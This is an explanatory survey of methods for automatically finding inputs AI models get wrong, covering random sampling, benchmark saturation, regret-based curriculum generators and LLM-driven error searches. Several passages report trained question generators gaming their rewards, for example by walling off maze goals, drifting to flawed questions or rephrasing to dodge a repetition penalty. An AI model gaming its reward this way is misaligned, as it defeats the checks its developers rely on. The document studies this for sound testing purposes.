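# Automatically finding the inputs an AI model gets wrong: curriculum generation and uncertainty quantification

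## Why search for a model's failures instead of sampling test questions?

People who build or rely on an AI model need to know which inputs it gets wrong. The usual method is to give the model a fixed list of test questions and count the errors. In automated failure search, a program chooses or writes each new test based on how the model did on earlier ones, to find more errors with a limited amount of testing. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but engineers had already built such methods for aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars.

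The target model is the model under test, and an input is whatever the tester gives it, such as a question, a contract to summarise or a piece of code to repair. The oracle is whatever is used to judge whether the output is wrong, which can be an answer key, a program, a human grader or another model. In its guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reduces a safety evaluation to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" To answer it, the tester has to supply both an input and an oracle.

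Suppose a company is testing an assistant that answers questions about dates. A tester asks how many days there are from 20 February to 5 March 2028, and the assistant answers 13. The right answer is 14, because 2028 is a leap year. A simple calendar program can serve as the oracle that detects the error. This question is a failure case, a single input on which the oracle judges the target model's output wrong. If the assistant makes the same error whenever an interval spans 29 February, those failure cases form a failure mode, a group that shares a cause or an error pattern. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search system for language models, argues that failures should be grouped by how the model fails, not only by what the input is about. An assistant that reads "5/3" as 3 May instead of 5 March will also get some questions about February wrong, but those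 errors belong to a different failure mode.

A tester can run and judge only a limited number of inputs, called the query budget. A generative model can take seconds to produce a single output (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *ProEval*), and reliable judging often needs human raters or an expensive judge model. Full evaluations across several models and datasets can cost thousands of dollars. So it matters which inputs the tester picks, and the right choice depends on what they want to learn.

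### How often a model fails, and where

A tester may want to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, or to find the inputs on which it fails, perhaps to fix those failures. People often confuse these two aims, and a test that serves one can be nearly useless for the other.

The *ProEval* paper distinguishes estimating a model's performance from discovering its failures. Let f(x) be a score for how badly the target model does on input x, and let p(x) be the probability of x in the test distribution, which ideally matches ordinary use. Estimating performance means computing the average score S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx. Discovering failures means finding the failure region, the set of all x for which f(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the score at which an output counts as a failure. The failure region doesn't depend on p(x), so it includes a leap-day question the model gets wrong even if users rarely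 ask it and it therefore has little weight in the average.

Engineers who test vehicles and aircraft in simulation divide their work in a similar way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes three tasks: finding any example that makes the system fail (called falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that only the third is worth doing, because a method that estimates the failure probability also builds up a distribution of failures, from which the tester can take individual failures and identify the most likely one.

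Methods that steer towards failures while estimating the failure rate also find examples of those failures. With plain random sampling, a tester may get a low estimate without finding any failures. Falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). A single failure, however alarming, gives almost no information about how often the system fails.

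### What random sampling costs

Random sampling draws inputs from ordinary use without regard to earlier results. It is a very good way to estimate a failure rate that isn't small. If a model fails 20% of the time, 400 random draws give an estimate with a standard error of two percentage points, regardless of how many possible inputs there are.

Random sampling is slow to find rare failures. If the failure rate is p, the first failure takes 1/p draws on average, which is 1,000 draws at a rate of 0.1%. The number of draws needed also varies widely. At that rate, a tester who draws 1,000 inputs has a 0.999^1,000 chance, or about 37%, of finding no failures.

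If a model answers 3,000 randomly sampled questions correctly, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 draws without a failure is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. (Statisticians call this the rule of three: n draws without a failure bound the rate at roughly 3/n.) An assistant that answers a million questions a day with a failure rate of 0.1% would give a thousand wrong answers daily.

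Finding failure modes takes even more draws, since one failure case rarely reveals its cause. Suppose the 0.1% divides evenly among ten failure modes. Each then turns up once in 10,000 draws on average, so a tester who wants five examples of a particular one needs an average of 50,000 draws. Engineers had the same problem before language models became the main concern. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) explains that because safety-critical systems are designed to be safe, direct random sampling needs an enormous number of trials to uncover a failure. People who evaluate generative models often shrink their test sets to save money, which makes rare failures even easier to miss.

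A static test set, a collection of inputs and answers fixed before the target model is tested, can be much harder than a random sample of ordinary use. But the questions stay the same while models improve, so eventually the best models get few of them wrong. This has happened with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the best model on 1 September 2026 was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 95.45%, or about nine wrong answers. The fourth-placed model was one percentage point behind, or two questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, no longer runs the benchmark on new releases, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it under "Legacy Evaluations".

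Many other benchmarks are in a similar state. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning roughly that the top five models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. Larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but the evidence for this is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

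Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can reflect real mastery of a task. Their measure depends on how well a benchmark separates models, so it can also be high when the top models all score equally badly. For a tester who wants to find failures, the more basic problem is that nine wrong answers are very little evidence from which to work out a common cause. The leading model would get only about one in 22 further questions of the same kind wrong, and those failures would be limited to the sort of question the benchmark's writers had in mind.

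### Choosing the next test

A tester can use the results so far to decide what to test next, rather than drawing more questions at random. Two families of methods do this. Curriculum generators and related search procedures produce new inputs in response to the target model's successes and failures. Uncertainty methods estimate where errors are likely, or where too little is known to tell, and focus testing there. With the date assistant, a curriculum generator might start with intervals inside one month and, once the assistant answers those correctly, move on to intervals that cross the end of a month, including February. An uncertainty method might instead take 50,000 questions from the company's logs and pick out the few hundred that the assistant seems most likely to get wrong. Some systems combine the two approaches.

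A curriculum is a sequence of tasks that someone chooses or writes in response to the learner's results. For example, a driving instructor moves a pupil from quiet streets to roundabouts, and goes back to quiet streets if the roundabouts go badly. In failure search, the learner is the target model, although the tester may not intend to teach it anything. The generator is the model or program that writes the new inputs.

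Uncertainty quantification means putting a number on how unsure a prediction is, and the number is useful only if it is related to accuracy. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Because calibration is a property of many predictions, it doesn't rule out confident errors, which are wrong outputs that the uncertainty measure rates as high confidence. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 99% confidence to 10,000 answers will still get about 100 of them wrong.

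Testing takes a lot of resources, so testers often use a surrogate first. This is a model that needs fewer resources and predicts the right answers or the target model's scores. Teachers use a mock exam in this way to guess who will fail the real one. An acquisition function then uses the surrogate's predictions to rate every untested input, and the tester runs the input with the best rating.

It also matters why a prediction is uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Someone who doesn't know whether 2100 will be a leap year has this kind of uncertainty and can remove it by looking up the rule. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. "How many days is it from Monday to Friday?" has two acceptable answers, four or five, depending on whether one counts both ends, and more study won't reveal which one the questioner meant. A model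 may be uncertain about that question without lacking any knowledge, so a tester who treats all uncertainty as a sign of weakness will waste queries on ambiguous inputs.

### The model's uncertainty and the tester's

The literature uses "uncertainty" for both the target model's uncertainty about its own answer and the tester's uncertainty about the target model, but one can be high while the other is low.

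If the assistant answers the leap-day question with 13 and is 98% confident, it has hardly any uncertainty, and its answer is a confident error. A tester who has never tried a leap-day question doesn't know whether the assistant can handle one, and so has a lot of epistemic uncertainty about the target model. After watching the assistant get twenty such questions wrong, the tester is almost sure that it will get the next one wrong too, though the assistant is still as confident as it was before.

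Testers estimate the target model's uncertainty from its own output, such as the confidence it states or how much its answers vary when they repeat a question. They usually measure their own uncertainty with a surrogate model. In *ProEval* the surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score for each untested input, with a margin of error that shrinks as results come in on related inputs. The margin can shrink even when the target model's answers stay erratic. If the target model gets a certain question right half the time, testers can estimate that rate quite precisely from a thousand attempts, but the next answer will be as hard to predict as the first.

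Testing guided by either kind of uncertainty alone will miss some failures. A tester who queries only inputs the target model is unsure about will never find its confident errors. If the tester instead queries only inputs where they can't yet predict the model's behaviour, they will move on from the leap-day questions as soon as the pattern is clear. That is sensible for mapping the model's behaviour, but it won't collect many failure cases.

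### What a search error rate measures

Reports on failure search often give an "error rate". This search error rate is the share of the inputs chosen by the search that the target model gets wrong, and it can be misread as the model's error rate in ordinary use. Suppose the date assistant gets every leap-day question wrong and all others right, and that leap-day questions make up 0.1% of what users ask. A search that finds one of these questions early and then tries variants of it might get 90 wrong answers in 100 queries, for a search error rate of 90%. A less effective search might reach 20%. In both cases, the assistant's error rate in ordinary use is 0.1%.

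Published error rates vary with the search method in this way. In the ProbeLLM experiments, Huang and colleagues ran three search methods against Llama-3.1-8B, with the same generator and with starting questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects. The model got 46% of the questions wrong under PAIR, 67% under AutoDetect and 86% under ProbeLLM. Huang and colleagues use the error rate to measure how efficiently a search exposes failures under a fixed budget, which is reasonable if the failures are real.

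Comparisons between target models are less reliable. Starting from MMLU questions, ProbeLLM reached 47% on Grok-4.1-fast and 36% on DeepSeek-V3.2, but the search adapts to each model, so the two figures are based on different questions.

A high error rate in a search also doesn't show that a model is unusually bad. In many domains a search can almost always find some failure, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a paper on finding likely failures in systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, and the failures vary widely in how likely they are to occur. To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, a tester has to reweight the search results to correct for how much more often the search picks each input than it would occur in ordinary use, as in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023). But nobody has a ready figure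 for how often real users would ask a question that a generator has just made up.

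## How does a curriculum generator decide which task to pose next?

Most of the theory behind curriculum generators comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The total reward it collects in one attempt is its return. An agent that practises in a single maze may memorise the way out and fail in other mazes, so researchers train agents on many. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" for designing such training environments automatically. The developer leaves some features of the environment open, such as the positions of the walls, and a teacher program fills them in to suit a student agent that is still learning. Each finished maze is a level. The teacher is a kind of generator, and the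 student is its target model.

A teacher and a tester both need tasks that the student can't yet do. Which ones they pick depends on how they score a task.

### Why rewarding failure alone goes wrong

Dennis and colleagues point out that if the teacher places walls at random, they rarely form anything as intricate as a maze, so the student gets little practice with hard layouts. If the teacher is instead rewarded whenever the student does badly, training pushes it to wall off the goal, because that is the surest way to make the student fail. Neither the student nor someone testing it would learn anything from a maze that can't be solved.

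Regret removes this incentive. It is the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the student's return. If the goal is unreachable, the best achievable return is 0 and the student also gets 0, so the regret is 0 and the teacher earns nothing. The difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable return for a maze that the teacher has just built. The method that Dennis and colleagues propose, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), estimates it with a second agent. The student, or protagonist, and the second agent, or antagonist, each make several attempts at the same maze, and the teacher's reward is

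estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's mean return.

The antagonist's best attempt serves as a proxy for what is achievable, and averaging the protagonist's attempts makes the estimate less noisy. Three mazes show how this changes the teacher's choice.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's mean return | Reward for failure alone (minus the protagonist's return) | Estimated regret |
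|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Rewarding the teacher for regret instead of failure alone changes its highest-scoring task from the walled-off goal to the winding corridor, which is hard for the protagonist but evidently solvable.

During training, the teacher and the antagonist learn to raise the estimated regret, while the protagonist learns to lower it. Once the protagonist masters the corridor, its mean return rises to 0.9 and the regret there falls to zero, so the teacher has to build a different maze to earn a reward. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves, without a hand-written difficulty schedule.

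Dennis and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealised version of this game. A student that minimises its worst-case regret will solve every solvable level, provided that a single strategy can do so and that the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread among successes and the spread among failures. The second condition is demanding. Under the scoring that Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) give for a standard maze benchmark in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, a student scores nearly 1 for reaching the goal almost at once, 0.1 for reaching it on the last permitted step, and 0 for never reaching it. The successes are spread over 0.9 while the gap between success and failure is only 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

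A more practical weakness of PAIRED is that it can miss failures the protagonist and antagonist share. The two train on the same levels, so they tend to lack the same skills. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random layouts the student can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route and the student has to fetch the key first. If neither agent has learned to use keys, both score 0 on such a maze, so the estimated regret is 0, the same as for a walled-off goal, although the true regret is close to 1. PAIRED's teacher is therefore not rewarded for building mazes that need the key, and Mead and colleagues found that its students did extremely poorly on test mazes of this kind.

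### Replaying levels and editing them

Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) uses no trained teacher. It draws levels at random, runs the student on each, and gives each a score meant to approximate regret. It stores the high-scoring levels and alternates between drawing new levels and replaying stored ones. Replay favours levels with high scores and levels the student hasn't seen for a while, whose scores may be out of date because the student has kept learning. In a stricter variant, the student learns only from replayed levels, and new levels are used only to find candidates for replay.

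PLR also has no antagonist, so it has to estimate regret from the student alone. For this it uses the student's value function, a running prediction of the return the student will get from its current position. Two estimates are common:

- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the student has ever had on the level and subtracts the predicted value, averaged over the steps of the attempt. If the student's best return was 0.9 and its predictions average 0.3, the score is 0.6.
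- Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which events turned out better than the student predicted, and counts every disappointment as zero.

Both estimates depend on the student having done well at some point. If the student has never solved a level, it has no high return to compare with and rarely does better than expected, so the score stays low even if the level is solvable.

ACCEL extends PLR with small random edits. It takes a level that scored well, moves or adds a few pieces, scores the result and keeps it if the score is high. A slightly altered version of a solvable, instructive maze is often solvable and instructive too. Over many rounds, the edits can build up to mazes that random generation would almost never produce.

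Replay methods have mostly done better than trained teachers. *PAIRED*'s teacher tends to settle on a narrow range of levels. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED performs comparably to the replay methods when the agents get extra rewards for varying their choices and other fixes are added. Mead and colleagues acknowledge the improvement but say that trained teachers still tend to do worse than replay methods.

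### How well the estimates track regret

All of this assumes that the estimates resemble regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption and found that the common estimates, including those used by PLR and ACCEL, track the student's success rate instead. True regret worked well as a guide to training in settings simple enough to compute it, which supports the theory behind these methods.

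Rutherford and colleagues' main test used a simulated robot that steers towards a goal using laser range readings. They took the best student that PLR had trained with the MaxMC score, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across ten bands of success rate, from levels it never solved to levels it always solved. Then they ran the student on these levels again and compared the scores with the results. MaxMC didn't correlate with whether the student sometimes but not always solved a level, and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL did a little better, but it was so noisy that it ranked many mastered levels alongside useful ones. They suspect the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees only a small part of its surroundings can't predict its return well, and both scores are calculated from that prediction.

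As a result, the student spends much of its practice on levels it has already mastered. Such a score would be even less useful to a tester, because it rises with the success rate and so leads away from failures.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed dropping the estimates and measuring learnability directly. If the student solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. They interpret p as the chance that the student has a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement, so the product is a rough measure of expected improvement. It is also the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt, which is largest when the outcome is hardest to predict.

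With its default settings, Sampling for Learnability draws 5,000 random levels, runs the student on them, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of each training batch then comes from these 1,000 levels and half from fresh random levels. After 50 updates, the method selects a new set of 1,000. It outperformed random levels, PLR and ACCEL in four environments. On fast simulators, the extra runs take much less time than the training itself.

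Rutherford and colleagues evaluated their students by searching for failures. They drew 10,000 random levels that were known to be solvable, ran the student ten times on each, and picked out the levels where it did worst. Then they ran it again on those levels and reported only the second set of results. The second run matters because a student can do badly on some levels by chance. A student that solves a level half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing ten times in a row, so among 10,000 such levels, it would fail all ten runs on about ten of them.

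### Building the maze as the student explores it

Sampling for Learnability can only choose among randomly generated levels. Mead and colleagues argue that this becomes a serious limit as environments grow, because levels that require a new skill make up a shrinking share of random draws. A trained teacher could build such levels deliberately, but it is hard to train because it has to place every wall before the student moves and then gets one reward for the whole maze, which gives little information about which decisions mattered.

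DEGen has the teacher build the maze during the student's attempt. The student sees a five-by-five patch of squares ahead of it. Whenever new squares come into view, the teacher fills them in before the student takes its next step. The teacher gets a reward for each piece of maze based on what the student does just afterwards. It doesn't build areas that the student never sees, which in an ordinary maze add noise to the teacher's reward. The mazes also vary between attempts because the student takes different paths.

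DEGen also uses a new estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which measures how far the student falls short of its predictions, whereas PVL measures how far it exceeds them. Suppose the student's predicted return is 0.3 at the start of a stretch, 0.7 in the middle and 0.2 at the end, with no reward along the way and ignoring the discount that makes later rewards worth less. The prediction of 0.7 suggests that a good outcome was within reach, but the student ended up expecting only 0.2, so the estimated regret is 0.5. MNA averages such shortfalls over stretches of different lengths and over the whole attempt. A value function can be far too optimistic about an impossible maze, so Mead and colleagues set a level's score to zero if the student has never solved it.

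They trained students with each method and then tested them on hand-designed mazes that the students hadn't seen. The table gives the percentage of attempts solved, averaged over eight training runs. The grid sizes are those of the training mazes. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to storage places.

| Method and score | 13×13 | 13×13 with key | 17×17 with key | 21×21 with key | Sokoban |
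|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76 | 52 | – | – | 0 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88 | 68 | – | – | 2 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83 | 29 | – | – | 36 |
| PLR, MNA | 92 | 84 | 77 | 43 | 36 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86 | 72 | – | – | 51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91 | 90 | 57 | 31 | 21 |
| DEGen, MNA | 96 | 93 | 78 | 80 | 49 |

On the small mazes with keys, most of the gain comes from the new score, MNA. Switching PLR from MaxMC to MNA raises its result from 29% to 84%, and moving from PLR with MNA to DEGen adds another nine points. With MaxMC, PLR does worse than random levels. The main evidence for DEGen's way of building levels comes from the largest mazes, where it reaches 80% and PLR with the same score reaches only 43%. At 17×17 the two perform about equally, but a DEGen run takes about 26 hours, compared with seven for PLR. Mead and colleagues gave each method the same number of student updates,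 not the same computing time.

In Sokoban, however, ACCEL does much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC suits domains where difficult levels are common among the solvable ones, but they proposed this hypothesis after seeing the result. No single score seems to be best everywhere. These figures also measure how good a student each method produces, and a method could find more failures than its rivals and still train a worse student.

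### Proposers for language models

A language model can write practice questions for another model or for a copy of itself, so researchers have applied the teacher-student setup to text. ReverseGen (2024) trained a proposer to write queries that draw unsatisfactory responses from a target model, then used those queries to make training data for the target. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes coding tasks with high learnability and solves them, and running the code shows whether a solution is right.

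Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a method that needed neither existing questions nor a program to check the answers. They start with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them, and train the two in turn. For each question, the Solver produces ten answers, and the most common one becomes the provisional answer key. If q is the share of the ten answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

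1 − 2|q − ½|,

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when five answers match, 0.4 when eight do, and 0 when all ten do. After this training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the method keeps those for which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on these, with a reward for each answer that matches the provisional key.

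The share q measures agreement among the Solver's answers, whereas the success rate in the learnability formula measures correctness. Suppose the Solver is the date assistant, and the question is the leap-day one whose right answer is 14. If the Solver says 13 all ten times, the Challenger gets no reward and the question is left out of the training set, even though the Solver's true success rate is zero. If it says 13 six times and 14 four times, the Challenger gets a reward of 0.8, the question goes into the training set, and the Solver is rewarded for saying 13.

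Even so, the method worked for a while. Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, by 6.49 points across seven maths benchmarks. The questions also became harder. The Solver from the end of the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's.

The majority vote became less reliable as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each round against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. The majority answer matched GPT-4o's 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. GPT-4o presumably also makes more mistakes on harder questions, so its errors may explain part of the decline. A separate check against answers from Google's Gemini showed a steeper fall for the same size of model, from 71% in the first round to 49% in the third and 42% in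 the fourth. The problem also occurs outside R-Zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that train on their own majority answers to existing questions, reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. Training on a wrong majority answer makes the model give that answer more often, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by a larger margin.

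A wrong majority answer is a flaw in training data, but it may be what a tester is looking for, because a sound question that the Solver usually gets wrong is a failure case. GPT-4o judged the majority answer wrong for 37% of the third round's questions. R-Zero can't identify these questions because its only oracle is the majority vote.

The 4B model's performance dropped sharply after the third round. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because a much smaller model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that training on self-made data also narrows the range of a model's outputs and amplifies its biases.

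### What the 2026 successors change

Several groups have since tried to repair R-Zero. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much more recent OpenAI model, to judge whether R-Zero's questions were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or ambiguous definitions. R-Zero's agreement filter should have improved the data but made it worse, as only 27.64% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid.

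The agreement score was supposed to keep the tasks hard but solvable, but it doesn't distinguish hard questions from flawed ones. When a question is missing a condition, different solvers fill the gap differently, which splits the vote. A Challenger rewarded for split votes will therefore drift towards such questions, much as a teacher rewarded for a student's failure drifts towards mazes whose goal is walled off.

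Li and colleagues also checked that invalid questions harm training. They trained two copies of a model on separate sets of 1,273 questions, which shared the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 on the maths benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the other model.

The questions were also repetitive. In a sample of 200 from the fifth round, three types made up 59.5%. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, and it split the most common type into 22 clusters. Each cluster therefore looked fairly rare and drew only a small penalty.

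R-Quest checks that each question is valid and novel. Before the loop starts, the solver learns from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol to answer "invalid" when it finds a flaw in a question. During the loop, the solver responds to each new question nine times, and if most responses are "invalid", the proposer gets a negative reward. To check novelty, a frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and a single match in type reduces the reward to zero. A question passes this check about 43% of the time if 10% of the batch shares its type, and about 6% of the time if 30% does. Only questions that pass both checks earn the reward for splitting the solver's answers.

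After ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Quest's maths average was 51.92, while R-Zero's had fallen to 34.60, below the untrained model's 46.17. GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions valid in every round from the fourth on. That figure may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.6-Sol also supplied the labels from which the solver learned what counts as valid. This problem doesn't affect the benchmark scores.

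The validity check may discard the questions a tester most needs, so the rejected questions are worth examining closely. On 297 held-out questions, the solver from the tenth round rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones. Its average success rate over the valid and invalid groups was 72.93%, which implies that it accepted only about 59.5% of the valid questions. A trainer can tolerate this loss because the proposer will write more. But the model that has to solve the questions also decides which are valid, so the valid questions it rejects may include many that it can't solve, which are the ones a search for failures is meant to find.

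The other successors mostly change how they interpret the solver's answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps the majority vote as the answer key but filters questions by difficulty and by the ratio of votes between the two most common answers, to catch cases where the vote is too close to trust. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer when several solvers disagree. This could expose an error that one solver makes every time, provided that another solver doesn't share it, which is the same condition that applies to PAIRED. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that a split vote is often an unreliable guide for agents that use tools to answer questions about images, because it shows that the solver is confused but not whether the question calls for a tool.

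### What a failure finder should reward

A curriculum for training skips the inputs that the model always gets wrong. Learnability, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0. MNA likewise gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved. This makes sense for training, because a student that never succeeds at a task never receives the reward it needs to learn from. But a tester most wants to know about these inputs, because the model fails on them every time.

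A better score for failure search is v(1 − p), where v is 1 for a valid task with a known right answer and 0 for any other task. The table compares this score with learnability for valid tasks.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Failure score 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

For tasks that the oracle marks only right or wrong, the failure score equals regret, because the best achievable score on a valid task is 1. Regret is therefore the right quantity for a failure finder, even in environments where choosing tasks by learnability produces better students. The problem is with estimates of regret that require the student, or an antagonist with the same training, to have succeeded.

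Those successes also proved that the task was solvable. A failure finder that keeps tasks with p = 0 needs another source of proof. For a maze, an ordinary path-finding program can determine whether a route exists, and if there is a locked door, the program only has to keep track of whether the traveller holds the key. For the date assistant, a calendar program computes the right answer. A task can also be built from a known solution. Dennis and colleagues describe an earlier method, asymmetric self-play, in which a demonstrator completes a task before setting it for the learner, so every task comes with evidence that it can be done. Where none of these methods works, the proof has to come from a human expert or another model, ideally one that is stronger than the target model and was trained differently. If the check lets broken tasks through, a generator that is rewarded with v(1 − p) will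 learn to produce them. The answer keys can also be wrong, as a later section discusses.

A failure finder's reward also has to fall as examples of a failure mode accumulate, or the generator can keep repeating the same one. In PAIRED, the teacher leaves the winding corridor because the student learns to solve it. A model under test doesn't learn, so its leap-day questions would keep earning the full reward. A tester who wants five examples of each failure mode could give full reward for the first five and none after that. If the tester groups the examples by wording, the generator will get around the limit by rephrasing, as R-Zero's Challenger in effect did.

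The failure score can require fewer answers from the model than learnability does. R-Zero has the Solver answer every question ten times to measure how evenly the answers split. A tester with a reliable oracle can ask the model ten different questions once each, then repeat only the ones it gets wrong to separate consistent failures from occasional ones.

The failure score is weakest at the start of the search. If the target model succeeds on nearly everything that an untrained generator writes, the generator is almost never rewarded and has little to learn from. Starting from tasks of medium difficulty could help. A tester might first look for tasks that the model solves about half the time, make small edits to them as ACCEL does, and keep the edits that lower the success rate until they reach tasks that the model never solves but the path-finder or the calendar program still can.

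## How does automated search find a language model's errors?

R-Zero's Challenger and the other trained proposers have to learn from rewards before they write useful questions. Most failure searches for language models skip this training and prompt an existing language model, the generator, to write the tests. They then run the target model on the tests and use the results to choose what the generator works on next. The generator stays fixed, and the search steers it only through its prompt, which might contain a topic, a passage of text, or earlier questions marked right or wrong.

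A tester needs only paid access to a generator model and the target model to start such a search, which works even if the target's weights are secret. The difficulty is getting correct answers to grade the target against, because a generator that has no more information than the target can't identify the target's errors. Most of these methods therefore give the generator help that the target doesn't get, such as a source text, a web search or a way to run code.

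### What each method looks for

*AutoBencher* (2024) treats building a benchmark as an optimisation problem and searches for questions that are hard for current models. The tester names a topic, the program retrieves related pages over several rounds from a source such as Wikipedia, and a language model uses them to write questions and answers.

Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), published in 2025, looks for tasks on which a model does unexpectedly well or badly. Its generator invents these tasks using only its own knowledge. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes obscure errors expensive to find, because much of the budget is spent steering the generator away from familiar topics.

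*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims to produce plain descriptions of how a model fails, backed by new questions that test each description. The tester supplies an existing benchmark and a short statement of what counts as a relevant question. The target model answers the benchmark, and a second model, the profiler, reads the graded answers along with the target's step-by-step reasoning. The profiler writes down a guess about what goes wrong, then a question to test it. The method keeps questions that the target gets wrong and that differ enough from one another. It then groups the questions and guesses under short descriptions, which the paper calls tasks. It chooses these descriptions one at a time, each time adding the one that most helps a small language model predict the text of the whole collection.

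This produced hundreds of descriptions across several models and subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, tended to accept a false claim if the prompt repeated it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exaggerated the link between quantum computing and human-level AI.

Forecasting, one of the subjects tested, needs no answer key. Suppose a model gives event A a 50% chance, and gives event B a 40% chance if A happens. The chance of both must then be 20%. If the model says 35%, the tester knows that at least one of its three numbers is wrong without waiting to see whether A happens. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4o's forecasts scored 0.62 on a measure of inconsistency when DeepSeek-R1 wrote them and 0.33 when the weaker Llama-3.1-70B did.

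Brown and colleagues also tested the profiler with and without access to the target model's reasoning. With access, it wrote harder questions about legal contracts, but there was little difference for questions about common misconceptions or the politeness of a remark. The reasoning presumably helps most when the answer depends on a chain of steps. Including it also makes the prompts long. A run with 40 questions takes about a million input tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), or 25,000 per question.

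### Stochastic Error Ascent

To find facts that a model doesn't know, Song and colleagues split English Wikipedia into 28.8 million paragraphs. Asking 25 questions about every paragraph would take 720 million questions and cost about $1.5 million at the prices they paid to test GPT-4o. Their method, Stochastic Error Ascent (SEA), instead uses a fixed budget to look for the set of paragraphs on which the model has the highest average error rate.

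To decide where to look next, SEA uses an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw 40 paragraphs at random from across Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories.
2. Have GPT-4o read each paragraph and write 25 multiple-choice questions with answers. Some are rewordings of others, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't pass for ignorance.
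3. Put the questions to the target model, which doesn't see the paragraph, and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Mark every paragraph with an error rate above 0.5 as a source error, and take it out of the pool so that the search can't return to it.
5. For each source error, find the 50 most similar paragraphs left in the pool. To save time, SEA first compares article summaries and then looks only at paragraphs inside the closest articles.
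6. Pick 40 of these paragraphs at random and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

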